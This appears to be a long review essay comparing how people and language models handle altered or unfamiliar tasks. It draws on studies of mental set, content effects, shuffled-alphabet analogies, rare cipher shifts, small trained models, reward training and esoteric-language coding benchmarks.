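People can also acquire a habit within minutes and then fail an easy problem because of it. In 1942 Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After five problems with this solution, Luchins gave people one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The usual method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the first jar and pouring off enough to fill the third (23 − 3 = 20).

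*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that in Luchins's jar experiment, over 80% of people who had practised a long method missed a shorter one. Luchins then gave them a problem that only the shorter method solves, such as measuring 25 units with jars of 28, 76 and 3. The answer is 28 − 3, but the long method gives 42. Of these people, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group that had never practised the long method.

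This closely resembles the altered puzzle in which a reasoning model had to measure three gallons and one of the jugs held exactly three. The people had learned their habit from five problems and the models from training data, but both used a method that had worked before and missed a much easier one.

Chess players show the same effect. Saariluoma (1990) gave six players positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one, and they chose the better one only 11% of the time. Another six players of similar strength saw nearly the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they chose the less familiar solution 69% of the time. The second group must have checked the familiar idea against the board and dropped it when it failed. Models that gave the famous answer to an altered riddle apparently skipped that check.

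In Bilalić and colleagues' experiments, a familiar solution lowered expert chess players' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, though the effect was smaller for stronger experts. The pattern is roughly similar in language models, where the strongest generally lose the least performance when researchers rename a task's parts.

### Experts under changed rules

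Bridge is a card game in which partners first bid on how many rounds they will win and then play out their cards. Frensch and Sternberg (1989) had experts and novices play altered versions of it against a computer. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits, and others affected how the game worked. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes the deeper change as a change to the bidding procedure. Experts had more trouble with this change than novices did, whereas novices had more trouble with the superficial changes. The experts still played the altered game better, so here too the group with the larger drop had the higher score.

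Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, so nobody is an expert at it yet. They seem right about expertise, but their objection doesn't affect the comparison with models, which also have to apply old skills under new rules.

Wiley cites a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues that more closely resembles giving a model a rule in its prompt. Participants read about a tax law that disallowed certain standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the law correctly, even though they had just read it. Similarly, when operators were swapped, many models could match a new rule with its description but still ran the program the old way.

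Other evidence about experts is less reliable. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled repeat of the study found that people with more experience handling liquids did better.

### Believable and unbelievable arguments

People's reasoning also depends on what a problem is about. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards could disprove the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A, which might have an odd number on its back, and 7, which might have a vowel. Many people choose A and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

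Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same as for the rule about vowels. Familiarity may not fully explain the difference, because a rule about what is allowed may also prompt people to look for cheats.

People's beliefs can help them reason, but can also mislead them. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Dogs need water too, so the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. People accept invalid arguments like this more readily when they believe the conclusion, and they tend to reject valid arguments when they find the conclusion absurd.

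Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues compared people with language models on such problems in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). Both were more accurate when the content of a problem supported the logically correct answer. They were less alike on Wason's task, where the larger models did much better than people and made different mistakes. In the logic task used by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 lost 16 points when the premises contradicted common sense. Given these results, people would probably lose some accuracy too.

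### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

The most direct debate over whether models generalize as people do concerns letter-string analogies. In an ordinary item, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must apply the same change to i j k l, giving i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, without any worked examples, solved many kinds of analogy about as well as people. They concluded that a general capacity for analogy had emerged in large language models.

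Critics suspected that such items were too similar to text the models had already seen. Hodel and West, and separately Lewis and Mitchell, tested models with shuffled alphabets, one of which begins like this:

```
Letters 1 to 8:   x y l k w b f z
Letters 9 to 14:  t n j r q a
```

Suppose x y l k changes to x y l w. The last letter has moved one place along the shuffled alphabet, so t n j r should become t n j q. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet by mistake would answer t n j s. In harder items the letter moves two places, so x y l k becomes x y l b, and t n j r becomes t n j a. In *Using counterfactual tasks to evaluate the generality of analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell found that people's accuracy stayed high with shuffled alphabets while that of GPT models fell sharply. They took this as evidence that the models' success depended on how similar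 the problems were to their training data.

In reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the models' errors on the altered items to difficulty with counting. These items require a solver to work out the positions of letters in an unfamiliar list, and language models of that time counted badly. The researchers gave 600 items to GPT-4 and 120 to a version that could write and run code, while 196 people answered six items each. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. With code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. GPT-4 used code without being told to, and only to find the letters' positions.

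GPT-4's mistakes were also fairly similar to people's. It followed a simpler rule that also fits the example in 46% of its errors, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. In the item above, t n j w would be such an error, since x y l w also fits the rule "change the last letter to w".

The reply does show that GPT-4 had some way of finding the rule and applying it to new material, since it can't have memorized answers to items in a made-up alphabet.

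The paper is much less convincing about why GPT-4 failed without code. The researchers told the ordinary version to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of thought first. They didn't test a version that reasoned without code, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. Counting is also a doubtful explanation for failures on the easier items, which only require a solver to find r in the list and read the letter after it. With 120 items, the standard error can be as large as 4.6 percentage points, so results described as "on par" could still differ modestly.

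Webb and colleagues accept that people don't need to write code for this task. Lewis and Mitchell are therefore still right on their main point that people could handle a shuffled alphabet unaided and the models they tested could not. Both sides used models without reasoning training, so their results are weak evidence of how later models would do.

### Puzzles with several right answers

A more recent study, *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026), focuses on which answers people and models chose rather than on accuracy. It used 270 small puzzles with three to eight correct answers each. In the main part of the study, 104 people attempted 100 puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each attempted every puzzle 100 times at a low reasoning setting. People answered 90.5% of these puzzles correctly, and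 the models at least 98%.

The researchers measured the variety of correct answers by *normalized entropy*. If a share p(j) of the correct responses gives answer j, and the puzzle has k possible answers, the score is

−Σ p(j) log₂ p(j) / log₂ k.

The score is 0 if every response is the same and 1 if all the answers are equally common. For a puzzle with four answers, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a score of 0.68. The scores here are averages for each type of puzzle.

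| Puzzle | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Find a shortest path through a maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Place rooks that don't attack one another | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Find a safe or mined square in Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Place one digit in a Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
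| Average | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

People gave the most varied answers to every type of puzzle, while GPT gave almost the same Sudoku answer every time. The three models' choices were closer to one another than to people's. Telling a model to answer as a human participant would, or raising its reasoning setting, didn't consistently bring its choices closer to people's.

The human column covers 104 different people, while each model column covers 100 runs of one model. One person who solved the same Sudoku 100 times might repeat an answer nearly as often as GPT did. The figures show that a group of people varies more than many copies of one model, which matters when a company uses thousands of copies, but they don't show that each person is more flexible than a model.

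A second part of the study, with 417 people, altered the puzzles without changing their correct answers. Outlining some squares in gold or mirroring the board shifted the models' choices far more than people's. Here too, pooling people's choices may hide individual habits. If half the people scan from the left and half from the right, mirroring the board changes each person's choice, but the overall share of people making each choice stays the same.

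People's answers to two consecutive puzzles were linked, while the models' answers were nearly independent. Solving the first puzzle may have affected how people approached the second, as in Luchins's water-jar experiments, but lasting differences between people, such as where each one starts looking, could also produce a link. The models also saw both puzzles in one image, whereas people solved them one after the other.

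Wang and colleagues also compared how hard puzzles were for people and for models, using people's solving time and the number of tokens in the models' reasoning. The two measures largely matched within each type of puzzle, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.72, but the order of difficulty across types differed. Arithmetic took people the longest and the models the fewest tokens, while mazes took the models the most tokens and were easier than average for people. Two versions of a task that are equally hard for people may therefore not be equally hard for a model, which complicates using people as a baseline.

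### Time, feedback and the direction of errors

People, like language models, are sensitive to small changes in a task, though the two differ in several ways. Both are more accurate when a problem's content supports the logically correct answer, and both can miss an easy answer because they try a familiar method first.

Disguising a task mainly slows people down, whereas early models usually failed the disguised version, as GPT-4 did on the renamed Blocksworld tasks. Reasoning models respond more like people. Both o1-preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked longer on renamed tasks and solved many of them.

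People correct themselves well when they get a sign that they have gone wrong. In the monster puzzles, solvers who made an illegal move went back to the rule they had broken and gradually learned to apply it. GPT-4, by contrast, gained little from feedback on the renamed Blocksworld tasks. Without a sign of failure, extra time helps people less. In an eye-tracking experiment, chess players who settled on a familiar but second-best move kept looking at it throughout the trial, and only some of the experts gradually looked elsewhere. The reasoning models that reverted to a famous puzzle had no sign of failure either, so their failure to correct themselves is not clearly worse than people's.

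People and models differ most clearly in the kind of errors they make on riddles. People tended to miss real tricks, while models tended to answer as if there were a trick when there was none. Prior exposure to the original riddles may explain much of this difference, and people who knew them by heart might make the models' kind of mistake more often.

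## Theory and training experiments on where the sensitivity comes from

Exposure to famous riddles can explain a model's errors only if something in training causes frequent text to lead to wrong answers. The simplest candidate is the training task, predicting text. A model trained this way learns which words are probable, and it may favour them even when a task's only correct answer is improbable.

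### A common cipher and a rare one

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "dog" becomes "qbt", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "pas". Decoding means counting back the same number of places, so a person who can decode one shift can decode any other. But people often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers and hints, and it is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12.

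In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same sentence in a common and a rare shift cipher and told it which shift to use. GPT-4 recovered the original sentence, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," from the common cipher, but decoded the rare one as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on this and other pairs of tasks.

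| Task | First version | Second version | Accuracy, first | Accuracy, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | Shift of 2 | 76% | 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | Take the first letters | Take the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 of x, plus 32 | 7/5 of x, plus 31 | 33% | 0% |
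| Sort numbers | Ascending order | Descending order | 82% | 80% |

The first version is much more common in every row except the last. (The formula with 9/5 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.) Sorting gives the clearest comparison. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in web text as mentions of its reverse, and GPT-4's accuracy fell by 48 points when the order was reversed. For numbers, mentions of the two orders are about equally common, and accuracy hardly changed. If reversing an order were hard in itself, both scores should have fallen.

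Frequency isn't a perfect predictor, though. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, the most common shift. McCoy and colleagues suggest that their sample of web text may differ from GPT-4's training data.

The probability of the answer also affects accuracy, even when the task stays the same. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable ones. In one sentence, "Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", GPT-4 changed the unusual name to "Annabeth" and "Copyright Users" to "Prophetic Users".

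Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. For a given coded message,

P(sentence | code) ∝ P(code | sentence) × P(sentence).

Only one sentence fits the code, so a perfect estimate of the first factor would settle the answer, but a model's estimate is imperfect and gives some probability to sentences that nearly fit. Suppose the model gives the correct sentence 0.9 for fit and a more ordinary sentence 0.01, and the ordinary one is 1,000 times as probable before the code is considered. Multiplying the two factors makes the wrong sentence about 11 times as probable as the correct one.

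A journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extends the tests to five models and finds similar effects. It claims only that improbable tasks are harder for language models, and explicitly not that they are impossible. In most of the tests, the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the low scores are weak evidence about what the models could do with it.

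### What reasoning training changed

The reasoning model o1-preview did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that it scored 100% on acronyms from first letters and 99.9% on acronyms from second letters. It scored about the same on both versions of the other tasks they tried.

Such high scores can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12, but only when the encoded sentence was fairly improbable. For the acronyms and the ciphers, it used far more tokens on the rare version even where accuracy was equal. The other three tasks showed no such difference.

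Reasoning did less to remove the effect of answer probability. On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The researchers suggest that the model may favour probable text both when writing its chain of thought and when choosing between possible lines of reasoning.

No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests on the leading models of 2026. *Adam's Law* (2026) provides more recent support, reporting that models do better at mathematics and translation when a request uses more common wording. It also proves, under certain assumptions, that common wordings are easier for a model to predict, but acknowledges that the link between easier prediction and better answers is still a hypothesis. The current evidence therefore supports a persistent effect of probability, but its size in the strongest models is unknown.

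### A stated rule against a learned one

The same reasoning can describe what happens when a prompt redefines a symbol. Each time the symbol appears, the model in effect chooses between the meaning in the prompt and the meaning it learned in training. In terms of odds,

odds of new meaning after the prompt = odds before the prompt × strength of the prompt's evidence.

The strength of the evidence is the probability of the prompt if the new meaning applies, divided by its probability if the old one does. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. The last column assumes nine independent uses of the symbol.

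| Symbol defined as "subtract" | Odds before | Evidence | Odds after | Right once | Right nine times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar "+" | 1 to 1,000 | × 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 42% |
| An unknown character | 1 to 10 | × 10,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 99% |

The prompt is equally clear in both rows, so the whole difference comes from the starting odds. This agrees with the swapped-operator experiments, where most models did worse with familiar symbols than with rare ones.

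The formula also predicts that worked examples will help, because each one multiplies the evidence for the new rule. GPT-4's accuracy at addition in base nine did rise steadily with more examples. In base eleven, however, a single example lowered its accuracy, which the formula can't explain without some added source of confusion.

Another prediction is that errors can compound. Once a model has written a line that treats "+" as addition, it predicts the next line partly from that one, which may act as evidence for the old meaning. This could explain why step-by-step reasoning helped Llama 3.3 with rare symbols but not with swapped ones, though nobody has tested this directly.

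Adjusting the illustration's two starting numbers can make it fit any single result, so only the order of several results tests it. It also leaves out the work of looking up an unknown symbol, and that work probably explains why new symbols hurt some weaker models more than swapped ones did. A proper test would measure how strongly a model expects each symbol's usual meaning, then check whether performance drops more when that expectation is stronger. McCoy and colleagues caution, about their own use of Bayes' rule, that a model may behave as if it weighed such probabilities without computing them, and the same applies here.

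### Small slips over many steps

A model can also know a rule, apply it nearly every time and still get most long tasks wrong. If it makes a slip with probability e at each step, the slips are independent and any slip spoils the answer, then

probability of success over n steps = (1 − e)^n.

A model that slips on 1% of steps completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. If the slip rate is e, the chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, so halving the slip rate doubles the number of steps the model can complete at that success rate.

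Shift ciphers provide some evidence of such slips. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. Its accuracy averaged 32% across all shifts, whereas it scored zero on most of them when it answered directly. If every letter were equally hard and the errors independent, 32% would mean about 85% accuracy per letter.

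Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. Counting back 25 letters gives the same result as counting forward one, so GPT-4 apparently decoded the largest shifts by counting forward. A model that had only memorized decoded messages would not be expected to show this pattern.

But slips can't explain all the results. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, even though that shift needs the most counting in either direction. Accuracy also rose from 26% to 70% as the hidden string became more probable. Words such as "mariner" were easier than nonsense such as "xcbrouw", although both require seven shifts of the same size.

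The renamed games allow another test. After ten moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy gap between ordinary names and placeholders was only about half as wide as independent slips would produce. At the opposite extreme, renaming would make about one game in ten impossible and leave the slip rate at 5% per move in the rest. The gap would start at about 0.09, as it did in the experiment, but then shrink to 0.06 by the tenth move instead of growing, because ordinary slips would spoil many sequences under either set of names. The measured gap lies between the two predictions, so renaming probably raised the slip rate in some games, broke the model's method in others and left many nearly unaffected.

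The formula also does not explain why an altered task has a higher slip rate. The cause could be a preference for probable text or a conflict with a learned rule, and a long task then turns a small increase in the slip rate into a large drop in performance.

### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

Nobody outside the companies that build the leading models knows exactly what data went into them, so researchers also train small models on data they control completely. In one very simple example, *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

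Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with a conventional program and wrote the solutions as strings of symbols. Each string lists the starting board, then the tile that moves at each step, then a full stop when the puzzle is solved. The model learned to predict the next symbol, just as a language model does. It solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, 2,996 of them with exactly the moves the program would have played. There are over ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorized the answers.

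Given a board that was already solved or one move from the solution, the model made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of over 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained no starting board that close. Yet every solution in it passes through a board one move from the end. The model had therefore been trained on a million examples of finishing the puzzle from such a position, but always after a long series of moves. It failed when the same position was the starting board. Its choice of move must depend on something besides the arrangement of the tiles, perhaps how many moves the solution has already taken.

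Bhatia points out that human learners show the opposite pattern, failing on the hard puzzles. The result also shows that a score of 99.9% can be weak evidence of how a model reached its answers, even when every test question is new.

### Chains of thought outside the training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, applied the same approach to written reasoning. They trained small models to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along in the alphabet, which turns LAMP into YNZC. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns LAMP into AMPL. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model must write the intermediate string before the answer.

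A model got the whole chain right 100% of the time on combinations it had practised. The researchers then trained it on three of the four possible combinations and tested it on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. It always wrote the intermediate string correctly but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. For LAMP, the model would write AMPL correctly and then probably replace the letters instead of moving the A, because it had always seen a replacement follow a move.

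Another test produced the reverse. The researchers trained a model to replace letters and then move one, then asked it to move the letter first. Its final answer was always right, but its intermediate string was always wrong. Both orders give the same answer, so the model could succeed by following the order it had learned.

Models trained only on four-letter strings similarly failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four.

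Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The failures on new combinations are good evidence that these models had not learned two separate, reusable operations. The 0% score on wholly new operations is less informative, because the prompts seem to name an operation without explaining it, and neither a model nor a person could carry out an unexplained operation they had never seen. Training on only three combinations also does little to make a model learn the parts separately.

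Their theoretical result is weaker than it may look. It bounds the expected loss on a test, a measure of error that can't exceed some value B:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n).

Here n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of examples. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no examples in common. If the training strings all have four letters and the test strings all have five, Δ is 1 and the upper bound on the loss is more than 2B. The loss can't exceed B, so the theorem rules nothing out once Δ reaches one half. It guarantees good performance when the training and test data are very similar, but it doesn't predict failure when they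 differ.

### Learning orbits without learning gravity

A third experiment tested whether a model that learns to predict accurately also learns the law behind what it predicts. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million weights on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems.

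The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. A program that searched for formulas to fit the predictions found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

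This comparison may be partly unfair, because a planet's own mass cancels out of its equation of motion, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow almost the same orbit. The orbit therefore reveals little about the planet's mass, which the force depends on and which the comparison model received directly. But missing masses can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the orbits do show.

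Vafa and colleagues infer that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The evidence for that is less clear, because a search program always returns some formula, and five strange formulas could be five attempts to fit the same poor predictions. It is safer to conclude that the model had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says the reason for the failure is still unclear and looks for it in the assumptions built into the model. An earlier system with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

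An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such models learn instead. When the researchers trained models on the game and then had them reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves, which was all the models had needed to predict the next move. A model can leave out any part of a task's structure that its training never tests, and the omission shows up only when the task changes.

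### How far small models speak for large ones

These experiments show that a model can predict almost perfectly without having a general method, but not how often this happens in large language models. Bhatia's model was trained only on solutions to one puzzle, whereas a large model is trained on explanations, exercises and programs on a vast range of subjects. The small models also never had to follow a rule stated in words, which most altered tasks require.

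Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further on new data) two language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, and found similar trends on the same letter tasks. This makes the results harder to dismiss as an effect of model size. But the experiment tests whether a model generalizes from a narrow set of new exercises, and a model can generalize badly from them while still handling clearly stated rules well. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers on both sides of the debate accept that failures in small open models may not carry over to the latest commercial systems.

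### Training that reduces the sensitivity

Reward training can help by turning a method that a model rarely uses into its usual one. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows this with multiplication. Some training examples gave only the answer, and others also showed the working. After learning to predict this text, a model sometimes wrote out the working and got the right answer, but it often just guessed. For two five-digit numbers, a guess is right about once in ten billion times. Reward training then made writing out the working the model's usual method.

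When worked examples were rare in the data, the model scored close to 0% if it always chose the most probable next token, because the most probable response was a guess. The model also had a method that worked, but this score did not measure it. Rewarding correct answers then made long, worked responses more common, and accuracy rose quickly.

The improvement depends on the model already being able to solve the task occasionally. If it makes 64 attempts at a problem during training, and each has a 1% chance of being right, there is a 47% chance that at least one earns a reward. At 0.001% per attempt, that chance falls to 0.06%, and the algorithm has almost nothing to reinforce. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its mathematics, treating further training as a shift of probability among skills that a model already has.

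Accuracy at forming acronyms from second letters rose from 3% with GPT-4 to 99.9% with o1-preview. This suggests that reward can help a lot, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because GPT-4 answered directly and o1-preview wrote out its reasoning first. Reward on ordinary problems could even strengthen a default method, which might be why some reasoning models treated altered versions of famous puzzles as the originals.

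Training on varied rules is a more direct remedy. In *LLM Game Rule Understanding Through Out-of-Distribution Fine-Tuning*, Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025) wrote many variants of solitaire in a formal language and fine-tuned models on questions about how a game would progress, with explanations of the answers. The models improved on the variants they had trained on and on rules they had not seen. The improvement on unseen rules matters more because it suggests that the models got better at reading rules in general, at least within solitaire.

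Van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, had less success with a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. Fine-tuning two models improved their analysis of the levels but did not significantly improve their solutions. The two studies are compatible. Questions about how a game progresses mainly test whether a model understands the rules, whereas finding a winning plan takes a further skill that training on descriptions of the rules may do little to improve.

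A very small amount of training on the altered task itself can also be enough. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models quickly learned an unseen combination of operations when it made up about 15 of every 100,000 fine-tuning examples. Developers can use this approach only for changes they foresee.

### Missing methods or faulty execution

Some researchers think that broad training has already given the leading models general procedures, and that the remaining drops are mostly errors in carrying them out. Prabhakar and colleagues found strong evidence that this can happen. GPT-4 scored 32% on their letter cipher but was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers. It could evidently do the arithmetic that decoding requires, so lack of the underlying method can't explain its low score on letters.

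Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes a similar view of newer systems. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that this came from a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. OpenAI makes those models, and Bubeck cited no new test on the same puzzles. Still, his claim is consistent with GPT-6-astra's nearly perfect scores on redefined words and Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop on renamed planning tasks.

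Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the Mystery Blocksworld tests, thinks that reasoning models mostly perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, a written chain of thought helps the model produce a suitable answer but doesn't record how the model reached it. Kambhampati's group found that training a model on incorrect or irrelevant chains didn't lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. This is good evidence against treating a chain of thought as such a record, but weaker evidence against the model using general procedures, because a network could carry one out internally without describing it correctly.

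Wrong answers can help distinguish the two views. A decoding slip should usually change a letter or two and leave a misspelt word. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse is fluent English with little relation to the coded message, so miscounting a few letters can hardly have produced it. The riddle results also suggest a pull towards familiar text, since models did worse on altered versions of the riddles they could recite best. If the newest models' errors are also slips towards familiar text, they should be more common on tasks with a well-known wrong answer than on equally long tasks without one.

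## Tests of creative problem solving under unfamiliar rules

To solve a problem creatively under changed rules, a solver must follow the rules and also find a useful idea that the instructions don't supply, such as an unusual method or an explanation for strange results. Researchers have tested for this ability with obscure programming languages, puzzle games, newly invented card games and simulated worlds with altered physics.

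### Combining, exploring and changing the rules

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. *Combination* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. *Exploration* searches a space of possibilities whose rules stay fixed. For example, a chess player might discover a strong new opening move that was always legal. *Transformation* changes the rules of the space, as nineteenth-century mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and arrived at new geometries.

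Transformation most clearly requires working outside the training distribution, because nearly all past examples follow the rule that must be dropped. The other two kinds can also require this, to a lesser degree. The parts of a combination may be common in training data even if nobody has put them together, and exploration can range from slight variations to parts of the space far from known examples.

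In most of the tests that follow, the researchers change the rules, and the model has to explore the resulting space. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can explore under unfamiliar conditions, but weak evidence that it would think of changing the rules itself.

### A new notation

The mildest change keeps the problem and replaces the language of the answer. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, used 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes. The best models solve all 80 in Python or JavaScript. The researchers asked for the same programs in five esoteric languages, which almost nobody uses for practical work. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. A Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play, a Befunge-98 program runs in several directions across a grid, and Unlambda builds everything out of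 functions. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of cells and change the numbers in them. This Brainfuck fragment adds the current cell to the one on its right:

```
[->+<]
```

As long as the current cell isn't zero, the program subtracts one from it, moves right, adds one and moves back. Reading "17" and "25" and printing "42" takes far more code, because the programmer also has to turn characters into numbers and the sum back into characters.

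The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-5.4 solved at its highest reasoning setting. The first five rows are from Sharma and Chopra's study. The last is from a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), in which the model could edit files and run programs any number of times. The follow-up left out Unlambda because Unlambda programs ran too slowly.

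| Help given | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language documentation | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Three solved examples as well | 2.5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Test results, up to five rounds | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Test results and a critic model | 3.8 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Test results, a planner and a critic | 5.0 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
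| Coding agent with tools | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 |

Without tools, no model scored above 11.2% in any of the languages, and the nine problems the top-scoring model solved were all among the 20 easiest. Repeated attempts helped little. When GPT-5.4 had only documentation, allowing it eight attempts at each Befunge-98 problem raised its score from 5.0% to 8.8%.

Sharma and Chopra take the gap between these scores and the 100% in Python as a sign that models do badly outside their training distribution. But the languages are both rare and, as the researchers acknowledge, hard by design, and the comparison with Python cannot separate the two causes. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had 684,596 projects tagged Python but only 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. Even a human programmer who knew Brainfuck well would find it much slower to write than Python.

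Rarity alone predicts the scores poorly. Models did best in Befunge-98, which had fewer tagged projects (86) than either Brainfuck or Whitespace (125). Every model in the first study scored zero in Whitespace, but it was the easiest of the four languages for agents with tools. Even Kimi K2.5, the weakest agent in the follow-up, solved 31% of the problems in Whitespace but no more than 6% in any of the others. The test conditions must therefore have contributed a good deal to the zeros. Models in the first study could see the results of test runs for up to five rounds, so that feedback alone was not enough. The agents in the follow-up also had unlimited runs and a workspace where they could keep useful code from one problem to the next.

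The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly, although nothing in their instructions suggested this. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500 bytes of output passed every test. When the researchers banned generators, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the advantage came from working in a familiar language rather than from Python itself.

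This resourceful solution makes an unfamiliar task familiar again, as a solver might by swapping the letters back in a relabelled game of tic-tac-toe. In Boden's terms it is a combination, because the agents took an old idea, programs that write other programs, and applied it where it was useful. The ban also shows how much weaker the agents were when they had to work in the new language directly.
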